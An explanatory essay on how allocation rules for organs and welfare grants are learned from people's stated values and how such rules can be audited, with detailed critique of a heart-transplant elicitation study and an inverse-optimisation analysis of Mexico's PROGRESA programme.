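# Checking Learned Allocation Rules Against the Values of the People Affected, and Who Should Audit Them

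## What a learned allocation rule is and what there is to check

An allocation rule is the procedure that decides who receives a scarce good. More than 100,000 people are on US waiting lists for an organ, and a donated heart can go to only one of them. Welfare offices have fewer cash grants than poor households, and housing agencies have fewer flats than applicants. Somebody has to put the claimants in order. For decades the usual tool was a set of priorities that a committee of experts wrote down. Some newer rules come partly from data: a computer estimates, from people's answers or from past decisions, how much each consideration should count. The result is a learned allocation rule. (Many papers say "policy" where they mean an allocation rule.)

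### Where the formula comes from

The US rule for donor lungs shows how the committee works. When lungs become available, a computer gives each compatible patient a score out of 100, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national rules, lists the weights in its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025). A patient could earn up to 25 points for a poor chance of surviving a year without a transplant and up to 25 for a good chance of surviving five years with one. Another 25 were for children and for people who had donated an organ, 15 were for blood type, antibodies or height that make a match hard to find, and 10 were for being close to the donor hospital.

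In November 2025 the network's board held an emergency vote and raised the share for distance from 10 points to 15 out of 100, reducing the other shares in proportion. The board wanted to simplify logistics so that organ agencies would follow the ranking. In May 2026 patients and surgeons posted many objections on the comment page of OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. One Californian, who had nearly died waiting, wrote that patients in the same situation would now die. Two directors of a Florida lung programme argued that older people with scarred lungs, who may need an organ from far away, would lose offers. Several commenters said that the network's lung committee had unanimously opposed the change.

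A second way is to learn the weights from people. This requires a value function, a formula that scores people or results by how much someone thinks they matter. Economists also call it a "utility function" or "social welfare function". Elicitation means asking people structured questions to estimate their value function. The most common question is a pairwise comparison, in which people see two options and say which is better.

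*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) did this for kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Committees had set the priorities using what the paper calls ad hoc weights. The researchers first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient ought to count, and took the three most popular kinds: age, health habits such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 people then compared all 28 pairs of eight invented patients. A standard statistical model turned their choices into scores, so that the chance of people choosing one patient over another equals the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with the same cancer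 scored 0.003.

A value function measures how good a result is. Someone still has to find the rule, meaning the procedure that produces good results, and a computer can do that search too. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) formulates the general problem as choosing d to maximise W(U(d)), where d is a division of the goods that the available supply permits, U converts d into the benefit each person gets, and W is the value function over those benefits. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes both steps, learning a value function from 26 people and then training a neural network to allocate hearts by it.

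In practice, people combine the methods. Zilberstein and colleagues note that the lung weights themselves drew on an exercise open to anyone, in which participants said which of two factors should count for more.

In allocation, the "value function" is what people are supposed to approve of. The phrase has another meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. There it means the total reward the program can expect from a given situation onwards, which is a forecast and doesn't depend on whether anybody approves of the reward.

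### Two candidates and one weight

Suppose one organ is available for two candidates. Candidate A would gain 10 years of life from it and has waited 1 year. Candidate B would gain 6 years and has waited 5. Let the value function be a weighted sum, with weight w (between 0 and 1) on years gained and 1 − w on years waited.

A scores 10w + 1(1 − w), which is 1 + 9w. B scores 6w + 5(1 − w), which is 5 + w. So A comes first only if 1 + 9w > 5 + w, which means w > 0.5. A person who sets w at 0.55 gives the organ to A, by 5.95 to 5.55. A person who sets it at 0.45 gives it to B, by 5.45 to 5.05. Their weights differ by only 0.1, but that difference decides who gets the organ.

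The weight also can't be interpreted without its units. If waiting is measured in months, A has 12 and B has 60, and A wins only if w exceeds about 0.92. Anyone who asks the public for "the weight on waiting time" has to specify the unit.

Elicitation uses the same arithmetic. The candidate with more years to gain wins if w is greater than the gap in waiting divided by the sum of the two gaps, here 4/(4 + 4). A person who picks A therefore has a w above 0.5. A second pair, with gaps that put the threshold at 0.75, halves the remaining range, and five such answers narrow it to a width of about 0.03. Real studies have more weights to estimate and participants who answer less consistently, but many narrow the range in this way.

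An examiner learns much less from easy pairs. If C would gain 12 years and has waited 1, while D would gain 2 and has waited 5, then C wins at any w above 0.29. The people at 0.45 and 0.55 would both choose C, so an examiner who tested a rule only on pairs like this would find that it agreed perfectly with both of them. Similarly, when Freedman and colleagues replaced their scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, mostly the same patients got kidneys in their simulations. Exact numbers matter when they change the order, as w does for A and B.

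A person's stated values are the considerations they say should count, whether in a survey, comparison, interview or meeting. A rule's implied values are the weights that would make its actual decisions the best ones. An agency that gives the organ to B has acted as if w were below 0.5, even if it describes its priorities differently in its leaflets. But this inference depends on the treatment effect, which is how much receiving the good changes a person's outcome. If B would actually gain 9 years, choosing B fits any w up to 0.8, and the agency may give years of life much more weight than it seemed to.

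Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, make this point about whole programmes, using PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty scheme, as their case. They use the term "welfare weight" for how much a rule counts a given benefit to one kind of person relative to another. A ranking that puts poor households first may reflect a higher welfare weight on the poor. It may also reflect equal weights, if the poor gain more from the money, or even a higher weight on the rich, if the poor gain much more.

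### Four steps at which values can be lost

Between what people care about and what happens to a patient there are four steps:

1. from what people value to what they answer;
2. from their answers to the learned value function;
3. from the function to the rule that is supposed to maximise it;
4. from the rule to results in the world.

People may answer carelessly or have no settled view to report. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked more than 400 people about the same kidney cases. On average, people changed their answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and they did so more often when the two patients' scores were close. The choice between A and B is such a case for someone whose w is near 0.5, so answers are likely to be least consistent where the exact weight decides who gets the organ.

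The formula can also have the wrong shape. A person might think that anybody who has waited more than four years should go first, and consider years of life only after that. No single w reproduces this person's choices. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which drew on interviews with 20 people about kidney allocation, warns that a type of model that fails to capture how people reason can make the resulting decisions less reliable and less trusted. Researchers can test a function on held-out questions, which they keep out of the learning step and use only to see whether it predicts the answers. The functions in the heart study got 75.8 per cent of such questions right. That figure alone doesn't show how many of the wrong predictions came from a badly shaped formula and how many from people who wavered. Combining people's weights can also misrepresent them.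 The average of 0.45 and 0.55 is 0.5, which makes A and B tie, though neither person thinks they do.

An optimiser can also use a learned function in ways that people's answers don't support. In the kidney study, the scores of 1 and 0.24 reflect how reliably people preferred one patient to another. They don't mean that saving the first patient is worth saving four of the second, and nobody asked the participants about numbers of patients. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties between plans with the same number of transplants. Making the best choice today may also lead to worse results over the year. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025) gives the example of a patient with blood type AB, who will be easier to match later. It can therefore be right to pass over that patient now for one with type O. Researchers can measure this loss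 by simulation. Zilberstein and colleagues report that their optimised rule reached 95 per cent of the score attainable with perfect foresight, against 66 per cent for the current US rule. Both percentages are calculated using the learned function, so they can't be used to detect a mistake in it.

The last losses happen after the rule takes effect, because people respond to it. In 2018 a new US heart allocation rule gave fairly high priority to patients on a balloon pump, a device in the aorta that helps a failing heart. The share of patients whom doctors supported with one until transplant rose from 7.0 to 24.9 per cent, according to Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*. They allow that some of these pumps were medically justified, but so large a rise is hard to explain by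 sicker patients alone. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Staff can also set the ranking aside. US organ agencies may skip the list when an organ is at risk of spoiling. Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*, put the share of organs allocated out of sequence at about 1 per cent in 2019 and 18 per cent in 2024. A New York Times investigation in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) described a kidney that went to a man 3,557 places further down the list. No choice of weights would have prevented that, but federal scrutiny apparently did help, since Anagnostides and colleagues give an out-of-sequence rate of 9 per cent by early 2026.

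No single method checks all four steps. Repeating a question exposes inconsistent answers, but a consistent answer can still misstate what a person cares about. Held-out questions test whether the function matches people's answers, and simulation tests whether the rule follows the function. Inferring values from the rule's decisions checks the finished rule as a whole. If those values differ from the ones people stated, something went wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show at which step. Checking the last step requires records of actual allocations and their results.

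### Why accuracy and equal treatment are separate matters

A hospital could check the rule's predictions by seeing whether patients like A really live 10 years longer. This check matters because a rule with ideal weights and bad forecasts will give organs to people based on extra years they never live. But even perfect forecasts would not change w.

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, use a school that offers extra help before a leaving exam and trains a model to predict which pupils the help will get through. The model may be right every time and still take no account of how much passing matters to each pupil, or of how the help is spread among them. Rosenfeld and Xu define welfare as the average of each person's benefit multiplied by a weight that a planner chooses. Maximising accuracy is then a special case, in which the only benefit is a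 correct prediction and everyone's weight is 1. So a designer who aims only at accuracy has chosen a value function too, probably without noticing. (A held-out test also yields an accuracy figure, but what it predicts is people's answers rather than what happens to patients.)

Tests of group fairness check something different, such as whether men and women receive organs at the same rate. If A and B are both women, such a test cannot determine which of them should come first. A network might pass it at both w = 0.2 and w = 0.8, and would also pass if it gave organs to nobody. Rosenfeld and Xu object on this ground that fairness constraints can make benefits equal but cannot express how large those benefits are. Chen and Hooker make a similar point about mortgages, where a bank that looks only at group approval rates and predictive accuracy can miss how much more a loan may help a poorer applicant.

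Chen and Hooker also hold that maximising social welfare tends to promote equity across all groups, even if no groups are singled out for protection. That seems too hopeful as a general claim, because the result depends on the social welfare function, and a plain sum of benefits is the same whoever receives them. People who care about equality between groups can ask for the value function to include it, and the heart study included transplant rates for disadvantaged patients among its goals. People may then also disagree about how much weight equality should have relative to years of life.

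### Two questions

Can anyone check that a learned allocation rule reflects what the affected people say they value, and who has the standing to judge whether it does? The affected people are those who may receive the good, go without it or be investigated because of the rule. People disagree about which of these groups count.

To check a learned allocation rule against people's values, some researchers would ask people questions and test the learned function on new answers. Others would start from a finished rule and work out which values its decisions imply. Sceptics think stated values are too unstable to check anything against. Those who would ask people disagree about whether to ask about individual cases, general goals or the overall results of a rule. An audit is an examination of a rule against a stated standard. There are arguments for having it done by the authority that runs the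 allocation, by the people who live with its decisions, or by outsiders who depend on neither.

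## The case for asking people and testing the answers

The main argument for learning values from people's answers is that claims about what they value can then be shown to be wrong. A value function learned from a person's answers predicts what that person will say about a pair they haven't seen yet, and anyone can test the prediction by showing them the pair. By contrast, if a committee gives 25 points out of 100 to patients with a poor chance of surviving the year, its members can explain the number, but no observation would show that it should have been 20.

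The approach also asks people only about things they can reasonably judge. The current US heart rule has 68 priority tiers, and few people outside the field could say whether tier 14 belongs above tier 15, but many more could say whether they would accept fewer transplants for poor patients in return for fewer deaths on the waiting list. A computer can then search for the rule that produces the results they prefer.

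The predictions are often good, too. The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue passes surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Researchers learned a separate value function for each of a small group of its staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) gave an early accuracy figure of roughly 90 per cent, with many people answering as many as 100 comparisons. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports results for 14 participants on 50 new comparisons each. The functions predicted 83 per cent of the answers on average, and between 56 and 94 per cent for individuals, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

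### Comparing results instead of patients

The heart study by Zilberstein and colleagues goes further than most, because it runs from people's answers all the way to a working rule. They didn't ask which patient should get a heart (whether that is the better question is in dispute). They showed people outcome profiles, which are lists of the overall results of an allocation rule. Each profile had six outcomes, which varied over these ranges:

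- years of life gained per donated heart, compared with staying on the waiting list (5 to 22);
- the share of patients without a transplant who are alive a year after joining the list (50 to 100 per cent);
- the share of patients who get a heart within a year (40 to 100 per cent);
- the transplant rate for patients from economically distressed communities (20 to 80 per cent);
- the transplant rate for patients who are hard to match because they have blood type O or many antibodies (20 to 80 per cent);
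- the average distance a heart travels (0 to 1,000 miles).

On one screen, option B offered 0.7 more years of life per heart and 692 fewer waiting-list deaths a year than option A, but it meant 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from distressed communities. Participants could pick A, pick B or say the two were too close to call, and they could add a written reason.

The value function is a weighted sum of six outcomes, each rescaled so that its range has length 1. Fewer miles count as better. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. With a weight of 0.37 on years of life, going from 5 to 22 years, the full range, adds 0.37 to the score.

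### Why a weighted sum

Zilberstein and colleagues justify the weighted sum partly by proving that a weaker assumption, that more of a good result is never worse, doesn't make the problem tractable in general. Their proof uses all the profiles that do equally well on exactly half of the outcomes and get nothing on the rest. None of these profiles beats another on every outcome, so a person could accept any subset of them and reject the others. Knowing the person's opinion of one profile therefore doesn't help predict their opinion of another. The number of questions needed to find a profile that best suits two such people can then grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

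The proof is sound, but it has less force for six outcomes, which allow only 20 of these half-and-half profiles, compared with 184,756 for 20 outcomes. Many possible rules also fall between a weighted sum and no structure at all. They include thresholds, such as putting everyone who has waited four years first, and rules that count the tenth extra year of life for less than the first.

A better defence is that weighted sums predict well. Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks, decision trees and another standard method on the food comparisons, and the linear model was the most accurate. The linear model is also easy to explain to the people it describes, who can see its six weights and object to one of them. The heart study also ran a predictive test.

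### Finding the weights in about 40 questions

Each well-chosen question halves the remaining range when only one weight is unknown. With six weights, the possible combinations form a region in several dimensions that the method has to shrink from all sides. Zilberstein and colleagues do this in two phases.

The cutting phase starts with every possible combination of weights and repeats the following steps:

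1. Compute a central point of the remaining region.
2. Construct two profiles that would tie if the central point were the person's true weights, and that differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain.
3. Ask which profile the person prefers.
4. Discard the combinations that contradict the answer by more than a small slack of 0.01.

These cuts shrink the region quickly, but they can stall before the weights are precise, and nobody has proved a limit on how many questions they need. So if the region is still too large after 30 questions, the method switches to sieving.

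Sieving relies on a geometrical fact. Think of the weights as an arrow of length 1, and of each profile as another arrow of length 1. Under a weighted sum, the profile with the highest score is the one that points the same way as the weights. A search for the person's favourite profile is therefore also a search for their weights. The computer lays out millions of candidate profiles, close enough together that one of them must lie near the true weights, and throws out those that the cutting phase has already ruled out. Then it goes round a loop:

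1. Draw a small random sample of candidates and add the best one found so far.
2. Have the person sort the sample through pairwise comparisons.
3. Discard every candidate that, given this order, can't beat the top one.
4. Repeat until few candidates remain, and compare those directly.

The third step saves most of the work. If someone's preferences follow a weighted sum and they prefer x to y and y to z, they must also reject many profiles they have never seen, because those profiles differ from x in the same directions. In the basic version of the sieve, each round removes at least half of the candidates on average.

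The method guarantees that the learned arrow ends up within 0.05 of the true one, with a known limit on the expected number of questions. The proof assumes that the person has one fixed set of weights and answers every question from it honestly and without error. If the person exaggerates, the method will accurately estimate the exaggerated weights instead of the real ones.

Mistakes matter more here than in an ordinary survey because each question depends on earlier answers. Suppose the person from the two-candidate example whose weight on years of life is 0.55 gets the first question wrong. That question splits the range at 0.5, so a method that makes no allowance for mistakes discards everything above 0.5. Even if every later answer is correct, the estimate will rise towards 0.5 and go no higher. In simulations with random errors of up to 0.1 in the compared scores, the two-phase method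 kept the distance from the true weights below 0.35. That was 30 per cent less error than its most efficient rival, but still seven times the guaranteed distance.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated such failures for two other methods that choose each question based on earlier answers. When the simulated person's values changed drastically partway through and there were many features to weigh, both methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. When the person decided by a short series of yes-or-no tests but the method fitted a weighted sum, it found the best weighted sum and still made many wrong predictions. The methods worked better with small errors, and one remained efficient when people wavered only between nearly equal options.

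### What the held-out answers showed

Twenty-six people finished the heart study. They needed 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. Zilberstein and colleagues then gave each of them 10 held-out questions, chosen at random.

The learned functions matched 75.8 per cent of these answers, or 80.0 per cent excluding the 12 answers of "too close to call". Those 12 could count as matches only if the function gave both profiles exactly the same score, which is a harsh test.

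With a tolerance of 0.1, the figure rises to 91.2 per cent, because an answer then counts as a match unless the function scores the rejected profile more than 0.1 above the chosen one. Random guessing would also do better under this rule, since any choice between profiles with scores within 0.1 of each other counts as correct. The result therefore means that the function was seriously at odds with about one answer in eleven, rather than that it predicted 91.2 per cent of answers correctly.

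Ten questions are too few to judge how well a function represents any one person. If a function is right about someone 76 per cent of the time, it will often score 6 or 9 out of 10 by chance. The 26 people's scores varied by roughly as much as chance would produce, so the test can't identify the people whom the function misrepresents. The average across the 26 people is more precise, with a margin of error of 6 or 7 percentage points either way.

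The held-out answers can also be used to check the conditions of the proof. If everyone had answered without error from one set of weights, the learned weights would be within 0.05 of the true ones. Two profiles of length 1 with no negative entries are at most √2 apart, so no answer could contradict the function by more than 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. But nearly 9 per cent of answers contradicted it by more than 0.1, so some participants must have made errors, changed their minds or held values that a weighted sum can't express. Repeating some questions would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study didn't do that.

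Zilberstein and colleagues did look for values that a weighted sum can't capture. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing, and the researchers gave these explanations and the participants' earlier answers to three language models, which aren't bound to a weighted sum. The linear functions predicted 82.3 per cent of this group's held-out answers. The best language-model method predicted 79.2 per cent, but it was also given the linear function's prediction. Without that, the language models scored between 64.6 and 73.1 per cent.

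This is decent evidence that the explanations contained no large, obvious pattern that the weights had missed, but it isn't evidence that the linear function is better than the best alternative. The comparison is 107 correct against 103, out of 130 held-out answers from thirteen people. One of the language models had only 7 billion parameters and another was a "mini" version, and a stronger model might find more in the same explanations. The test also didn't include a simple function with a threshold, which would be the natural alternative.

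### Averaging 26 people

A rule needs a single value function, so the study took the mean of everyone's weights. The mean weights were 0.37 for years of life, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, 0.12 for getting a heart within a year, 0.10 for hard-to-match patients, 0.09 for patients from distressed communities and 0.04 for distance.

Zilberstein and colleagues defend averaging participants' weights algebraically. If each person's score for a profile is a weighted sum, the average of their scores equals the score under the average weights. A rule that scores highest under the average weights therefore gives participants the highest average score. If every individual estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, their average is too, so averaging doesn't add to the error.

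The algebra assumes that a gain of 0.1 on one person's scale is worth as much as a gain of 0.1 on another's. Whether this holds depends on the scaling. If each person's weights sum to 1, everyone has the same total. If each person's arrow has length 1 instead, a person who cares equally about all six outcomes has a total of 2.45, while a person who cares about only one has a total of 1. The paper acknowledges that averaging requires a common scale and that there are other ways to combine people's values.

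Averaging can also leave minorities underrepresented. Feffer and Heidari (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a population of two groups and counted how often the smaller one got its way when they disagreed. Even when everyone answered honestly, the smaller group got its way less often than its share of the population, and the shortfall grew as the groups' preferences moved further apart. If people answered strategically, the smaller group never got its way in any stable outcome where each group settled on a single way of answering. Transplant centres that stood to gain or lose hearts would have much more reason to exaggerate their answers than twenty-six academics do.

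For hearts, the worst case can't happen when no weight is negative, because it requires two groups with exactly opposite weights. Suppose that 70 per cent of people care only about years of life and 30 per cent care only about patients from distressed communities. The mean weights are 0.7 and 0.3. If the differences between profiles are equally likely in every direction, the minority wins about 26 per cent of the disputes, slightly less than its 30 per cent share of the population.

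In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose a fairer alternative to the ordinary mean: choosing the weights with the smallest total of squared angles to everybody's own weights. Under a symmetry assumption, they prove that this gives each group at least its proportional share of agreement over time. It made almost no difference on real answers about kidneys from 404 people, or on those from the Pittsburgh food charity, because the two averages nearly coincided. The ordinary mean failed badly only when they kept just the two features people disagreed about most. It then gave the worst-placed kidney respondent 0.3 times a proportional share, compared with 3.3 times under the alternative.

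This is less reassuring than it sounds, because one person's proportional share among 404 is tiny. When their kidney figures are converted back into plain agreement, the worst-placed person agreed with the collective ranking on only a third of pairs, whichever average was used. Averages leave some people out even when most of the group agrees. In the heart study, the weight on hard-to-match patients had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Since no weight is below zero, a few respondents must have cared about those patients a great deal and most others very little.

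### From weights to a heart rule

To turn the weights into a rule, Zilberstein and colleagues used a simulator based on historical records of donors and patients. For January to March 2019, they computed the allocation that would have scored highest with advance knowledge of which hearts and patients would arrive. They then trained a neural network to imitate those choices without that knowledge. For each new heart, the rule adds the network's correction to each patient's predicted gain in years of life and offers the heart to the patient with the highest total.

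They tested the rule on data from April to December 2019, comparing it with the current US rule and with a simple rule that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most years.

| | Mean weight | Current rule | Life years only | Optimised rule | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Alive after a year, without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
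| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score on the learned function | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the perfect-foresight score | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

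The optimised rule beats the current one on every outcome except distance, where the average heart travels 121 miles further. Under the mean weights, one extra year of life per heart is worth about 540 miles, so the extra distance offsets less than a quarter of a year of the predicted gain, which is more than five and a half years.

### Where the gain comes from

The score rose from 0.308 to 0.441. Multiplying each outcome's change by its weight shows that years of life contribute about 0.12 of the 0.133 increase, and all the other outcomes together add roughly 0.01. Survival on the waiting list has the second-largest weight, but it hardly affects the comparison because the four allocations differ on it by at most 0.3 percentage points.

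A designer could have achieved most of this gain without asking anybody. The rule that looks only at predicted years of life reaches 0.92 of the perfect-foresight score, and *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* found in 2025 that a rule of this kind was far better than the current one at gaining years of life. Respondents gave years of life the most weight, which is a reason to pursue them, but adding the learned weights to the rule raised its score only from 0.430 to 0.441.

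That step is small on the scale but may still matter to patients. Compared with the life-years rule, the optimised rule raises the transplant rate for distressed communities from 60.8 to 66.2 per cent and the rate for hard-to-match patients from 56.2 to 59.5 per cent, and it gives up only about 0.1 years of life per heart. Many people would consider that a good trade, but the evidence for it is thin. The lead is 0.011, and the participants' own functions contradict more than a fifth of their held-out answers by over 0.01. Averaging across people should cancel some of those errors, but not any that the participants share.

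The ratios of 0.66 and 0.95 also depend on where the scales begin. If the survival scale had started at 80 per cent instead of 50, with each percentage point worth the same, every score would fall by 0.168. No choice between rules would change, but the current rule's ratio would drop to 0.47 and the optimised rule's to 0.92. A safer measure is how much of the gap between the current rule and perfect foresight each rule closes, because the starting points cancel out. The life-years rule closes 77 per cent of it and the optimised rule 84 per cent.

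The ranges also don't match. The questions covered gains of 5 to 22 years per heart, but the current rule yields 4.53 and no simulated allocation exceeds 10.21, so all the real options are in the bottom third of the range or below it. If people value the first few years more than later ones, a single weight fitted across the whole range will be wrong for those options.

### Training and grading with the same yardstick

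The learned function that guided the optimiser also produced the 0.95 score, so the score shows that the optimiser worked. The paper describes the rule as aligned with human values, but the score can't confirm that. The only independent evidence is the held-out answers, which test each person's function separately. Nobody tested the averaged function on people who hadn't helped to make it.

A similar problem affects the estimates of years of life gained. Nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else, so the simulator uses statistical predictions. The optimised rule and the life-years rule both use these predictions to choose patients, and the results then count the predicted years as years gained. Suppose two patients would each gain 8 years, but the model predicts 6 for one and 10 for the other. A rule that follows the predictions picks the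 second patient and is credited with 10 years, while a rule that ignores them may pick either and is credited with 8 on average. The current rule doesn't use the predictions, so this effect may explain part of its apparent deficit.

It is hard to say how much selection contributes. The predicted gain more than doubles, and the predictions would have to be very poor for selection to explain all of that. The prediction models also drew on data from 1987 to 2022, which includes the test months, so even the forecasts weren't made entirely in advance. An independent set of survival models, fitted to other patients, would give a fairer test.

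### Who answered, and what nobody asked them

Zilberstein and colleagues sent the survey to academic communities. Of the 26 respondents, 14 had doctorates, 15 lived in the north-eastern United States and one lived in the South. The researchers note that 26 is comparable to the number of large US heart transplant centres, but the respondents didn't represent those centres, and the researchers didn't recruit from the waiting list. Another 22 people quit after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers dropped their answers. If those 22 people quit because the trade-offs seemed wrong or impossible to judge, the results exclude the people with the strongest objections to the method.

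Participants who finished had no chance to say whether they endorsed the result. They didn't see the averaged weights, the finished rule or its simulated effects. The weights imply, for example, that one more year of life per heart is worth a fall of between 14 and 15 percentage points in the transplant rate for distressed communities. A participant might accept that on reflection, or might be appalled and want to change some answers. Held-out questions can't reveal this because they have the same format as the questions used for learning. If the format leads people to neglect something, they will neglect it in both sets.

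In the food study, Lee and colleagues asked participants to answer 40 to 50 random comparisons while thinking aloud, and a computer learned a function from their answers. In a later session, participants wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to factors such as travel time and poverty. Some then answered 50 to 100 more comparisons to retrain the learned function. While writing her rule, one volunteer realised that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't count.

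The 15 participants who completed the study then chose between the two models of themselves. Lee and colleagues labelled them only "Model X" and "Model Y", and went through each case in which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the learned function and five chose the rule they had written. One man chose his own rule, which matched 76 per cent of his answers, over a learned function that matched 90 per cent. He thought a policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his answers to individual cases. By held-out accuracy he chose the wrong model, but it is hard to see who could overrule him about which one represents his beliefs.

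For the other four who preferred their own rule, the learned function had picked up patterns they disagreed with or had weighed the factors less well. Accuracy and endorsement usually went together in this small group, but only a test of endorsement could find the exceptions.

### A study that would close these gaps

A better heart study could keep the two-phase algorithm but change how it recruits participants and handles their answers. It would recruit people on the waiting list, heart recipients, relatives of patients who died waiting, clinicians and members of the public, and it would report each group's weights separately before any averaging. It would also ask participants who quit partway why they did, and keep the answers they had already given.

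The questions would cover results that real rules can produce, including the current rule's 4.53 years. Some held-out pairs would come straight from the simulator. One would compare the optimised rule with the life-years rule, because the learned weights are supposed to help with that choice. Repeating some questions, as the kidney study did, would show how often people contradict themselves, which limits how well any function can predict their answers.

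A study would also need to compare each person's function with four alternatives on the same held-out answers: equal weights for everything, years of life alone, a function with thresholds, and the weights of another participant chosen at random. If the other participant's weights predicted someone's answers as well as that person's own did, the questions would have measured what most people think and little about the individual. The heart study had 130 held-out answers. Detecting a difference as small as the one between 82.3 and 79.2 per cent would take more than a thousand, assuming that the two methods disagree on about 15 per cent of them.

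One group of people would supply the grading function used to train the rule, and a different group would supply the one used to score it. Separate survival models would estimate the years of life for training and for scoring.

At the end, participants would see the current rule, the life-years rule and the optimised rule side by side, unlabelled, with each rule's results and a few of the exchange rates it implies. They would choose one, or reject all three and say why. The researchers would announce beforehand what result would count against their method. If most people preferred the life-years rule, or couldn't tell it from the optimised one, asking each person 40 questions would have added little, since the life-years rule can be written without asking any.

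## The case for judging a finished rule by its decisions

An auditor can also start with the finished rule, infer which values its priorities imply, and only then compare them with the values people say they hold.

The argument for judging a rule by its decisions is that applicants live with those decisions, whatever the designers meant. An agency may consult widely and still end up with a rule that serves other ends, and examining the decisions can reveal this. The approach also works for rules that weren't learned from people's answers, such as a committee's points or an old poverty score, and for proposals, because a draft rule already produces a ranking. Rosenfeld and Xu suggest asking which social welfare function a policy is optimising, partly to check whether a rule built for a stated goal achieves it, which the heart study did not check.

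### Favour or benefit

A high rank can reflect either a larger benefit or a higher welfare weight. To separate the two, Björkegren and colleagues write the value of serving a household as a product:

value = w × (b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + b₃v₃ + a)

Each v is a treatment effect, such as the rise in the household's consumption, and each b is the weight on that outcome. The constant a is the value of serving a household regardless of the effects. The welfare weight w depends on the household's characteristics, such as its income. If a rule ranks households by the value computed from these terms, apart from random errors, each pair in the ranking gives an inequality that the weights should satisfy.

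Suppose there is one outcome, with b = 1 and a = 0. Group G gains 3 from a grant, group H gains 2, and the agency ranks G first. Then 3 times G's weight exceeds 2 times H's, so G's weight is more than two thirds of H's. The agency may favour G, treat the groups equally, or count G's gains for almost a third less than H's. Favouritism is easiest to detect when a rule passes over the people who would gain most. If the agency had ranked H first, an auditor could conclude that H's weight was more than 1.5 times G's.

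*Inverse optimisation* is the branch of mathematics that recovers goals from decisions. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026) applies it to the past plans of factory planners. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) explains that a single best decision typically fits a range of goals, and that observing the same decision repeatedly doesn't narrow that range. Seeing the agency make the same choice a hundred times would therefore tell us no more about its goals than seeing it once.

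Different choices do help. If the agency ranks another household in G that would gain 2 below a household in H that would gain 2.5, then G's weight must be less than 1.25 times H's. Together, the two choices put the ratio of G's weight to H's between 0.67 and 1.25, and choices among thousands of households with different gains can narrow that range much further.

Real rankings contain contradictions, so Björkegren and colleagues look for the weights that make the observed ranking most probable. In their model, the chance that G comes before H is e^(G's value) divided by the sum of e^(G's value) and e^(H's value). With both weights at 1, G comes first 73 per cent of the time. With G's weight at 0.5, this falls to 38 per cent. For a full ranking, the computer calculates the chance that the top household ranks above all the others, removes it, does the same for the second, and continues to the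 bottom. It multiplies these chances and searches for the weights that make the product largest.

The constant a strongly affects the answer. If a is 10 instead of 0, serving G is worth 13 times its weight and serving H 12 times its weight, so ranking G first shows that G's weight is more than 92 per cent of H's. The more an agency values handing out the grant for its own sake, the less a difference in benefit can explain a high rank, and the more that rank looks like favour.

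### What PROGRESA's ranking implied

PROGRESA began in 1997 and paid poor Mexican families an average of 197 pesos a month, then about 20 dollars, if they went to the doctor or sent their children to school. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score. They first labelled each household poor or not poor by income per head, then used a statistical formula to predict the label from characteristics such as household structure, indigenous language, occupation and housing materials. Village meetings reviewed the resulting list and changed a few cases.

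The programme suits this kind of audit because the government randomised when villages joined. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in summer 1998 and the other 186 in 2000. Comparing the two groups, Björkegren and colleagues estimate that the grants raised consumption by about 16 per cent on average and reduced sick days among young children by 0.165 per child, but hardly changed school absences. The grants raised consumption more for Indigenous households than for others.

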